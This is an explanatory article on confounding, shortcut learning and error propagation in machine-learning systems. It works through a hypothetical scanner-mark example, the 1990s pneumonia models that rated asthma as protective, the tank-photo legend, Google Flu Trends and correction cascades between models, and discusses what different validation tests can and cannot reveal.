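# Confounding, spurious correlations and error propagation in AI systems that were not properly validated

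## What confounding, shortcuts and error propagation are, and what validation tests

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. They collect, say, thousands of X-rays with a diagnosis attached, run a procedure that adjusts the model until its answers match the diagnoses, and then check it on X-rays not used in the fitting. A model can pass this check and still have learned the wrong thing, because the procedure picks up any pattern that goes along with the right answer, whether or not the pattern is evidence for it. Confounding is one way these misleading patterns, called spurious correlations, get into the data. Error propagation happens later, when other programs or people build on the model's wrong answers.

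### The basic terms

Suppose a primary school wants to sort its pupils by reading ability. Children with bigger shoes read better, because older children have bigger feet and more years of school. Age is a confounder, a factor that influences both an input (shoe size) and the outcome (reading), or how they were recorded, and so makes the two appear related. The link between shoe size and reading is a spurious correlation, an association in the data that does not reflect the relation a model should learn and that may not hold elsewhere. A model that sorted pupils by shoe size would have learned a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. The rule would work fairly well across the whole school but would be nearly useless in a single class of eight-year-olds. Moving from the school to the class is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train the model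 and the data it is applied to.

If the school has no reading scores, it might train the model on the number of library books each child borrows. Borrowing is then a label proxy, which is a recorded quantity used as the training target in place of the one that matters. Similarly, the cost of care can be used as a proxy for illness.

If the librarian orders next year's books from the model's list, the model's mistakes carry over into the order. This is error propagation, in which one component's errors pass to the components that use its output. It is called error amplification when the combined system errs more than a single component would. Engineers worked out the arithmetic of error propagation in search, advertising and driving systems between 2008 and 2018. The problem has returned with agents, which are language models that take several steps towards a goal, using tools or exchanging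 messages with other models.

### Confounder, shortcut and distribution shift

Researchers have often used "confounder", "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" interchangeably. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, traces one body of research under several names, including "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioners' faces. Many machine-learning papers call the misleading feature itself a confounder, but the survey recommends keeping that word for its causal meaning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still found no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

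Confusing these terms causes practical problems because the faults occur in different places. A confounder is part of the process that produced the data, so it exists before any model is trained. A shortcut is part of the fitted model. Distribution shift is a difference between two datasets, so nobody can find it by inspecting the model alone.

Any of them can occur without the others. A model that scores recordings of children reading aloud could ignore shoe size, even though age still confounds the relationship between shoe size and reading ability in the school's records. A shortcut may also keep working indefinitely. *Feature salience* (2026) describes learning from confounded associations as "not inherently problematic" because the model may transfer well to another population if the confounder affects both the input and the outcome through stable biological mechanisms.

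A shift in the data can also harm a model that has not learned a shortcut. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for detectors of synthetic speech in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. Telephone compression distorts genuine and fake recordings alike, so almost any detector does worse on phone calls, including one that learned the right features. Silence, by contrast, can be a shortcut. In ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and fake speech, the silent stretches differed strongly between the two classes because of how the fakes happened to be made. A detector that relies on this difference fails when it is absent. The difference nearly vanished in the test recordings of a later collection, ASVspoof 5, where the organisers had trimmed the silences. More training data would not necessarily have helped, since adding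 the ASVspoof 5 training recordings, which kept their silences, strengthened the association between silence and class in the training data.

### A worked example: the portable-scanner mark

A hypothetical hospital has 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 from patients with pneumonia and 1,000 from patients with healthy lungs. Its portable scanners print a small mark in the corner of each image. Staff wheel these scanners to patients who are too weak to walk to the X-ray room, so the mark appears on 900 of the pneumonia images and 100 of the healthy ones.

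A model that uses only the mark labels a patient sick when the mark is present and healthy when it is absent. It correctly classifies 900 sick patients and 900 healthy ones, for an accuracy of 90%. Its AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), is also 0.90. In 81% of such pairs, the sick patient has the mark and the healthy one lacks it. In another 18%, both have the mark or both lack it, so the model scores them equally, and each tie counts as half.

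At a second hospital, staff use portable scanners without regard to illness, and 30% of both groups carry the mark.

| Group | Share of X-rays, first hospital | Share, second hospital | Accuracy of the mark-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, with mark | 45% | 15% | 100% |
| Sick, without mark | 5% | 35% | 0% |
| Healthy, with mark | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Healthy, without mark | 45% | 35% | 100% |

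The last column applies to both hospitals because the model is the same. Only the shares change, which lowers the average from 90% to 50%. The 30% figure doesn't affect this result. If a fraction p of both groups carries the mark, the model is right about p of the sick and 1 − p of the healthy, which averages to 50% when the groups are the same size. When they aren't, plain accuracy can make the model look better than it is. If one patient in ten at the second hospital is sick, the same rule scores 66% because most patients are healthy and the model labels most patients healthy, but its AUROC is still 0.5.

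From the first day, at both hospitals, the model is wrong about every healthy patient with the mark and every sick patient who walked to the X-ray room. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst, is therefore 0% even at a hospital where its average accuracy is 90%.

Frailty, not the mark, is the confounder here if frail people are more likely both to catch pneumonia and to need a bedside scan. The same table could also arise without a confounder. Pneumonia may itself confine the patient to bed, so that the disease causes the mark, or the hospital may have collected its sick cases from intensive care and its healthy ones from a walk-in clinic. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) lists reverse causation and selection bias alongside confounding as sources of such associations. Treatment can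 also leave visible signs in an image. In one public imaging dataset, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube in place, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

### Why a random split cannot reveal the fault

The standard check is a held-out test, which uses examples that the developers set aside from the same data source as the training examples. Suppose they set aside 400 of the 2,000 X-rays at random. About 200 will show sick patients, some 180 of them with the mark, and about 200 will show healthy patients, some 20 of them with the mark. The mark-only model will again score about 90%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Setting aside more images would reduce the standard error, but the model would still score about 90%.

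The model's accuracy equals P(mark and sick) + P(no mark and healthy). A random split gives the training and test parts the same joint frequencies of mark and diagnosis, apart from sampling noise, so the shortcut works as well in the test as in training. The held-out test does detect overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training images and does badly on any others.

Choosing between models by held-out score can make matters worse by favoring a model that relies on a shortcut. For example, a model that used the lungs instead of the mark might be right 85% of the time at any hospital, but still score five points lower on the held-out data than the model that relies on the mark.

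Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated the problem by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could solve this task with at least three rules, using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on test pictures drawn in the same way, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy dropped to chance, which showed that the network had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues also repeat a story about laboratory rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze. The rats were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the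 rats could no longer tell the colours apart.

To reveal a shortcut, a test has to break the association between the cue and the answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for models that follow language instructions using what they see. In the test, the scene contains the visual cue that accompanied one task in training, but the instruction asks for a different task. The study also counts how often the model attempts the task that matches the cue, which distinguishes reliance on the shortcut from poor execution. For the X-rays, an equivalent test would include only healthy patients with the mark and sick patients without it, and the model that relies only on the mark would score zero.

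Matching patients works on the same principle. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a real model that predicted hip fractures from 17,587 X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.78 on a random held-out set. This fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture cases with non-fracture cases of similar age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, barely above chance, when they also matched on hospital variables, such as the make of scanner and the urgency of the order. Some of the performance lost in the first drop may have been legitimate, since age is real evidence about fractures, but the make of the scanner is not. MedTech Dive reported that the US Food and Drug Administration raised the same worry in draft guidance of January 2025, which said a model could become too closely fitted to the features of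 one scanner or clinical site.

### The dispute over the word "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whether it arose by chance or from a third factor. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the term this way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined the reasons given in 287 papers for objecting to a correlation. Twelve papers (4%) used a causal definition. The most common reason, given in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Papers also objected that the correlation was irrelevant to the task (104 papers, 36%), that it was harmful (80, 28%), or that a human would not use it (53, 18%). Many papers gave more than one reason or defined the term loosely, so the counts depend on the coders' judgement, but reclassifying a few papers would still leave the causal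 definition rare.

The grounds for objecting to a feature do not always lead to the same conclusion. The scanner mark is not part of the lung, and it stops working as a predictor at the second hospital. But an experienced radiologist knows that a bedside scan suggests a weak patient and might well give that some weight, so "a human would not use it" is a poor objection to the mark.

Each ground also leaves something for the researcher to decide. Relevance depends on the task. In the Darmstadt survey's example, a model sorting photographs of land birds and waterbirds may rely on the background instead of the bird, but the background would be the relevant part if the task were to name the habitat. No rule holds in every conceivable population, so a claim of generalisation has to name the population it covers, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely name one. Expecting a model to resemble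 humans is hard to reconcile with the ambition to outperform them.

One recent formal definition has the destination built in. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none:

P_train(answer | core, spurious) ≠ P_train(answer | core)

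P_deploy(answer | core, spurious) = P_deploy(answer | core)

By this standard, the mark is spurious for a model that will be used at the second hospital, but not for one that stays at the first, unless the scanning routine there changes. The standard doesn't account for patients who get a wrong prediction because the model relies on the mark, even when the routine stays the same.

Bell and Wang's best example of a useful non-causal correlation is between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. The two rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. A model could therefore predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night, even though changing the tide would not make the night brighter.

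A correlation can also be real and stable but a bad basis for decisions. Minority groups attract a lot of online abuse, so a mention of such a group helps predict that a post is abusive. But a filter that uses this correlation will also penalise harmless posts that mention these groups. Bell and Wang cite a 2021 study in which automatic filters often rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

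At the first hospital, a manager can count the scanner marks and correctly conclude that 1,000 of the 2,000 patients have pneumonia. But a doctor who uses the mark to decide whom to treat will give antibiotics to 100 people without pneumonia and send home 100 who have it.

### What each kind of test can show

Medical statisticians count the held-out test as internal validation, because its data come from the same population as the training data. External validation tests the model on data from a different place, time or population than the data used to build it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that some researchers split a single dataset and wrongly present the result as external validation.

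A real external test at the second hospital would expose the mark-only model, but a test at a third hospital that also uses portable scanners for its weakest patients would not, because the model would score 90% again. A lower score on outside data also doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Van Calster and colleagues report on 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median c-statistic, the medical counterpart of AUROC, was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68. About a third of the loss therefore occurred because the outside patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank.

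One external test is also weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next site. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external study "only a snapshot". Researchers tested a model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled c-statistic was 0.77, but the expected range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87.

A validation result can stop holding over time, even at the same site. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery, and its predictions have been compared with outcomes for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted a mortality of 5.6%, when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end it predicted 7.6%, when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its c-statistic, or AUROC, showed no steady decline because it measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Developers have to check calibration separately,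 by testing whether 8 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 8% die.

In response to such cases, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes local validation, which means testing a model at the site where it will be used, before it goes live and repeatedly afterwards. The hospital can first run the model in silent mode, recording its answers without clinicians acting on them and comparing those answers with what happened to the patients. Youssef and colleagues are somewhat suspicious of models that work equally well everywhere, and write that if a model predicted hospital readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how.

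Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, still consider external validation essential for any tool that will be used outside the setting where it was developed. The two tests can miss shortcuts for different reasons. At the first hospital, the mark-only model would pass local validation every month until someone changed the scanning routine, so repeated local tests would reveal the failure only after it had begun. External validation can give earlier warning if the outside site differs in a way that breaks the shortcut. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the tests to the intended use. For a model meant for one institution, it proposes local tests, then a silent trial, and a study of the effect on care if the model's predictions will influence treatment.

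Subgroup tests score the model separately for different kinds of patient. They can reveal the mark problem using only the first hospital's data, but only if someone groups patients by both mark and diagnosis. Scores grouped by age or sex could look even despite the problem. The groups that would reveal the problem are also small, since the 400 held-out X-rays include only about 20 healthy patients with the mark. Unequal scores are not always the model's fault, because the best achievable score can differ between groups (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, 2025). Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on the dataset. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results for methods that aim to remove shortcuts and found that those that did well on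 one popular image collection tended to do badly on another.

None of these tests tracks an error after it leaves the model. Tracking it requires testing the whole system, from the first input to the final decision, including the software and the people who act on the output. Si and colleagues treat a clinical tool as inseparable from its interface and the decisions it triggers, and they describe studies of real-world impact as "concerningly scarce", even for tools in routine use. A whole-system test can show that errors accumulate or that clinicians ignore an alert, but on its own it does not show which component to repair.

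Every test so far relies on the recorded answers being correct. A model trained on a label proxy will pass all these tests if the test data contain the same proxy. Even a label that records an actual diagnosis can be unreliable. Van Calster and colleagues report that when seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on 52.

### What "unvalidated" means

*The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) gives the usual definition of validating a model, which is establishing that it works satisfactorily for patients other than those who supplied its data. The mark-only model meets this definition if it is taken literally, because the held-out test used other patients and the model was correct for 90% of them. By contrast, Van Calster and colleagues hold that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients,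 measurements and practices keep changing. Si and colleagues agree that no tool is ever "fully validated". But if validation required certainty, no system would count as validated, and the term could not be used to tell systems apart.

A more useful definition calls a system unvalidated for a particular failure if people use it without a test that could reveal that failure, even if it passed other tests. The mark-only model has had a fair test for overfitting but none for a change in scanning routine. Regulatory approval does not guarantee that a system has had such a test either. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that many approved medical devices have had no external validation.

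## The 1990s: pneumonia models that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and some of the models learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, and the pattern would probably have held for new patients at other hospitals. But doctors who used it to decide whom to admit could have sent some of their most vulnerable patients home.

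### The project and its data

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project aimed to identify pneumonia patients who could recover safely at home. Hospital treatment cost roughly 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005).

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals in 23 US states. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The models received 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on a random 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest.

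The main measure was the death rate among patients a model predicted would survive. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The researchers calculated that detecting a difference in performance between logistic regression, the standard statistical method, and one of the other models would take about 450,000 test cases on average.

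Every patient in these records had been treated in hospital, but the researchers wanted to know who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues made the same assumption in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). They listed it as a limitation and, for this reason, called their safest group "low risk" instead of "outpatient". Both teams planned to use a newer dataset that included patients treated at home.

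### The asthma rule

Ambrosino and colleagues worked on a system that learned if-then rules, such as one that predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that, on one of the project's datasets, the system also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Cooper and colleagues did not report the asthma rule in 1997, so the story depends on the 2015 paper, but that paper's lead author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the original study.

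The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through hundreds of numerical weights that are hard to interpret. On one dataset, the best network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the gap was only about 0.02. The team considered the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

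Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but it gives each input a visible weight, so the researchers could set the asthma weight to zero or make it positive. Nobody had seen the rule inside a neural network; the team inferred it was there because the other methods had learned it from the same data. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the networks had "certainly" learned it, while Caruana wrote "probably" in the 2017 lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*.

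The researchers could have repaired the networks as well, for instance by retraining them without the asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar rules that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually intensive treatment, for example, a network might learn that pregnancy was protective and recommend sending them home.

### Why an accurate prediction can lead to a harmful decision

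Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia high-risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues attribute the low death rate to this treatment, and Caruana adds in his slides that people with asthma often seek help sooner. This is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues gave no figures on how the asthmatic patients were treated. Selection may also have lowered the death rate. If doctors admitted asthmatics with pneumonia so mild that they would have sent other patients home, the asthmatics in an inpatient database would have been less ill to begin with.

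Treatment is a mediator here, a step between asthma and survival that makes asthma look protective. It can be called a confounder only loosely, because a confounder has to influence both the input and the outcome, and intensive care does not cause asthma. Asthma would be a confounder in a study of whether intensive care saves lives, because it affects both who gets the care and how likely they are to die.

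Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die with ordinary care and 5% with special care, and that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die with ordinary care. Suppose also that the hospital gives special care to every asthmatic.

| Patients | Care | Share who die | Do the records include such patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Special | 5% | Yes |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 20% | No |
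| Without asthma | Ordinary | 10% | Yes |

A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else. If the hospital then withdraws special care from the patients with the lowest predicted risk, the asthmatics lose that care, and their deaths rise from 50 to 200 per 1,000.

The model estimates P(death | asthma), the risk for asthmatics under the hospital's current practice. The decision depends on P(death | asthma, ordinary care). The records contain no asthmatics who received ordinary care, so no model can estimate this second risk from them alone, even with more patients from the same hospital.

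External validation might also miss the error. A second hospital that gave special care to all its asthmatics would record the same death rates, so the test would confirm the rule. The model would also pass a subgroup test on asthmatics, since it predicts that 5% of them will die and 5% do. It would pass a silent trial too, because doctors would keep treating asthmatics as before.

The rule would fail at a hospital that gave special care to too few asthmatics. If a share s of asthmatics gets special care, their death rate is 20 − 15s per cent. If half of them get it, 12.5 per cent die, and asthma is associated with higher risk. But asthma still looks protective wherever more than two-thirds of asthmatics get special care. The real records came from 78 hospitals, so testing the model at a few more American hospitals of the period might well have made the researchers more confident in the rule.

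The direct way to measure the missing risk would be to randomly assign patients to hospital or home. Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical, since some severely ill patients would end up at home. They suggested randomising which doctors had access to the model instead, then comparing deaths, complications and the number of patients treated at home. Such a trial tests the decisions doctors make with the model. It could reveal the asthma problem, but patients would be harmed in the process, because the model would already be changing the outcomes it was meant to predict.

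Caruana concludes in his slides that whether a model is correct depends on its use. He considers the unrepaired pneumonia model good for health insurers but unsuitable for hospital admissions. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths needs the risk under the care patients receive, while a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it. An insurer would also need to know this if it used the predictions to decide which intensive care stays to pay for.

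### Reading a model term by term

Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalised additive model. This kind of model gives every input its own curve and adds up the results. Theirs also included a few terms for pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the starting score, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The score is in log-odds, which convert to a probability by p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to roughly 14% if the other terms add nothing. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the risk to at least about 30%.

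Because the model only adds these contributions together, a doctor can look at each curve separately. Logistic regression is a simpler version in which every curve is a straight line. A neural network can't be split into separate curves like this, so researchers need other tools to investigate what it has learned.

The additive model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. On this dataset, the researchers did not have to give up accuracy to get a readable model.

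The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the original researchers had not recognised these two as suspect. Caruana and colleagues thought these patients might also have received earlier and more aggressive care, but they did not confirm it. Caruana's slides also list heart disease.

Other odd terms had different causes:

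- The model rated patients aged 105 as safer than patients aged 95. Very few patients were that old, so Caruana and colleagues suspected mild overfitting.
- A missing result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, lowered the predicted risk. Doctors probably did not order the test for patients who looked healthy.
- The heart-rate curve had no patients at all between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The database recorded normal heart rates as zero, the same value it used for missing ones.

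The researchers can repair a term by setting it to zero or redrawing its curve, but they can't determine the correct curve from the records. In the invented example, setting the asthma term to zero would raise the predicted risk for asthmatics from 5% to about 10%, which is only half their risk with ordinary care. The correct figure has to come from medical knowledge or another study.

Deleting the asthma input and retraining the model can be worse than keeping it. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing one input changes the curves for the others, because inputs are correlated. Part of the asthma effect could move into the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease, where a doctor would be less likely to spot it. In his slides, Caruana therefore recommends keeping suspect inputs in the model, where people can see and edit their effects.

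### What a reader can miss

All this depends on someone recognising that a rule is odd. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous for a patient with pneumonia, but a harmful rule that agreed with their expectations would not stand out. The original project also had readable models, but its members still missed the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain. The rule-learning system in the 1997 comparison used between 90 and 427 rules at a time, which is a lot to check carefully.

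People also easily invent explanations for the patterns they see. The additive model's risk curve jumped at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might have changed patients' activity or insurance. They acknowledged that the jump could also have been chance or a correlation with something unmeasured. Reading the curve can't establish which explanation is right, because it shows only how the model reached its prediction.

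The problem is harder in larger models. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 3,956 inputs to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Its AUROC of 0.783 was almost equal to that of the best uninterpretable method, but it had more than 4,000 terms. Instead of examining them all, the researchers looked at the six terms that added most to the predicted risk of each of three patients. Such a list can help a doctor understand a high score, but it is poorly suited to finding another error like the asthma rule, because it would not include a term that wrongly lowers a patient's risk.

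### The tank story

A better-known story about a model learning the wrong pattern is probably a legend. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network classified the held-out photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own pictures. The original photographs showed tanks only on cloudy days and empty forests only on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

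The writer Gwern collected many versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it "probably never happened". The versions differ on the decade, the number of photographs, whether the tanks were American or Soviet, and whether the sun was shining on the tanks or on the empty forest. People who name a source usually cite another recent retelling. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus helped spread the story in 1992. He called it a "legend" in an article but dropped the word from a book published the same year.

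Gwern traces the story to a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled a talk he had heard about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who built a tank recogniser for the Army in the early 1960s. Kanal later remembered it as a success, and an earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removed overall brightness from the images. Gwern's reconstruction, which is partly guesswork, is that people who repeated Fredkin's question gradually turned it into a finding.

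Gwern agrees that biased datasets are a real problem but thinks the tank story exaggerates it, and asks why people repeat the story if they could cite deployed systems that became useless for this reason. The asthma case doesn't fully meet that challenge, because the team never used the neural network on patients. But its researchers and dataset are known, and Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern in the same dataset two decades later. The danger is also different, because photographs taken in different weather would have exposed the tank network's error, while data from new patients would have confirmed the asthma rule for as long as doctors kept giving asthmatics the same care.

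## 2008 to 2018: errors passed between models in search, advertising and driving

The pneumonia models in Pittsburgh took their inputs from patients' records, and a doctor would have seen the results. Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008, took its inputs from another piece of software, the company's search engine. Its estimates later went badly wrong, probably in part because Google's engineers kept changing the search engine.

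### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates what share of visits to doctors are for flu-like illness, but its figures come out about two weeks late. Google tried to estimate the same figures sooner by counting searches. According to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), the developers chose which searches to count by looking for the best matches between 50 million search terms and 1,152 CDC data points.

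With 50 million candidate terms, some will match the CDC's figures by chance. If only one unrelated term in 10,000 did, that would still be 5,000 terms. Other terms match because of the season. Searches about high-school basketball rose and fell with the CDC's figures because the basketball and flu seasons both fall in winter. Winter was a confounder, and the correlation between basketball searches and flu was spurious. The developers removed such terms by hand, but this works only for terms that look out of place. Searches about chapped lips might follow the winter just as closely without making anyone suspicious.

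Flu and winter usually arrived together, so a held-out test on weeks from ordinary winters could not have shown which of the two Google Flu Trends was detecting. The H1N1 pandemic of 2009 spread outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends missed it completely. Lazer and colleagues call this first version "part flu detector, part winter detector".

Google updated the model in 2009, and the new version eventually erred in the other direction. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. It overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the next season its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. One week's error helped predict the next, and the size of the error varied with the time of year, so ordinary statistical methods could have removed much of the error.

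A simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, with a mean absolute error of 0.311 compared with 0.486. A model that combined the two sources did best, at 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information about flu. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, Lazer and colleagues stressed that not every big-data project has these problems.

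They suspected that the overestimates came mainly from changes to Google's search service. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from how common certain searches were relative to all others, on the assumption that this had a stable relationship with illness. But Google reported 86 changes to its search service in June and July 2012 alone. If the search page started suggesting "flu treatment" to everyone who typed "flu", and searches for treatments rose by half, the model would estimate more flu even though no more people were ill.

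In June 2011, two months before the long run of overestimates began, Google announced that it had started suggesting additional search terms. In February 2012, it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" would return possible diagnoses. This may have prompted more people to look up how to tell flu from a cold. The researchers found that searches on this topic, and searches for flu treatments, correlated closely with the model's errors.

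This evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 search terms in the model, so the researchers could not rerun it with and without the changes. The more common explanation was that news coverage of flu had frightened healthy people into searching. Lazer and colleagues accept that this fear may have contributed in the 2012–13 season, but it can't easily explain errors that lasted for two years. The model had also worked during earlier flu scares.

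### How one model's change becomes another's error

A year later, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, described such dependencies more generally. It borrowed the programmers' term "technical debt", the extra work that a quick solution creates later. Software tools can trace which code relies on which other code, but far fewer can trace which models rely on which data. The paper draws on the engineers' experience and doesn't count how often each problem occurs, so it is better evidence of how errors spread than of how common they are.

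One problem is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues summarize as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model weighs its inputs against one another, so changing one input can alter the best weights for all the others.

Models that vote together can become entangled too. Suppose three models vote on 100 yes-or-no cases, and each is wrong about ten of them, with no overlap. The two correct models outvote the mistaken one, so the vote is always right. Engineers then improve model A until it is wrong about only five cases, all of which model B also gets wrong. Model A's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the accuracy of the vote falls from 100% to 95%.

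Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the model's developers knowing. For example, an advertising team might store its predictions of which users will click on an advert, and another team might find the file and use it to decide which articles to recommend. If the advertising team later changes the scale of its predictions, the recommendations will change too, and neither team will know why. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to a model's output. A team can also keep using a frozen copy of an input until someone has checked the new version, although the copy may go out of date.

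In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Changing the products affects which reviews people click on, and the review system learns from those clicks. The systems can belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's model can move share prices, which a rival's model uses as inputs. A model can also affect its own future training data, which researchers have studied in more detail since 2020.

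The clearest way for a repair to cause an error is a correction cascade. This begins when a team needs a slightly different version of an existing model and, to save time, trains a second model to correct the first one's output. Suppose model A always reads 2 too high, and model B learns to subtract 2. If the true value is 50, the two models behave as follows:

| Stage | Model A's output | Model B's output |
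|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 52 | 50 |
| After engineers repair A | 50 | 48 |
| After they also retrain B | 50 | 50 |

The repair removes model A's error but leaves the system's output 2 too low. A partial repair that cut A's error to 1 would leave the output 1 too low. A test of model A alone would show an improvement, and a test of model B on stored outputs from the old model A would show no change. Only a test of the new model A together with model B would reveal the error.

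Engineers also have to retrain any third model that corrects model B. Sculley and colleagues call the result an "improvement deadlock", because making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse. They suggest adding inputs to model A so it can handle both versions of the problem, or building a separate model.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and each step is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the probability that all ten steps are right is

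0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Each step fails in 5% of runs, but at least one step fails in about 40% of them. This is error amplification when measured by the share of runs with a failure. Since 2023, researchers have measured amplification directly in chains of AI agents.

If each of ten steps has a 5% error rate, a check that finds and repairs 80% of the errors at each step lowers that rate to 1%. The probability that all ten steps end up right is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. This assumes that the check never spoils a correct answer. It also assumes that the check can detect the errors the step tends to make, which is doubtful if engineers trained both on the same data. If the check catches only 20% of the errors, the probability is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%.

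The result also changes if the errors are not independent. If all ten steps tend to fail on the same difficult cases, fewer runs contain errors. In the extreme case, every step fails in the same 5% of runs, and the other 95% contain no errors. At the other extreme, no run contains more than one error, and half of the runs contain one. An engineer who knows only that each step is right 95% of the time can therefore conclude only that between 50% and 95% of runs are free of errors.

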